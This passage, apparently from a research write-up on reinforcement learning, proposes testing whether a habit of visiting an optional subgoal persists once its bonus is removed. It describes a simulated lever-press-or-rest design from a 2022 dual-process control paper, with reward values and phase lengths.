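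A direct test would remove the bonus, leave the subgoal within reach, and count visits while training continued on the task reward. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses a similar design, based on studies of animal habits, for a simulated agent that can press a lever or rest. At first, pressing has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, and resting always earns 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing earns nothing and resting earns 0.6 on average. The length of the first phase varies from 100 to 2,000 trials, so the test can show whether longer training makes the habit harder to lose. A version for optional subgoals would also need a condition in which visiting the subgoal doesn't reduce the task reward, because a habit is most likely to survive there.
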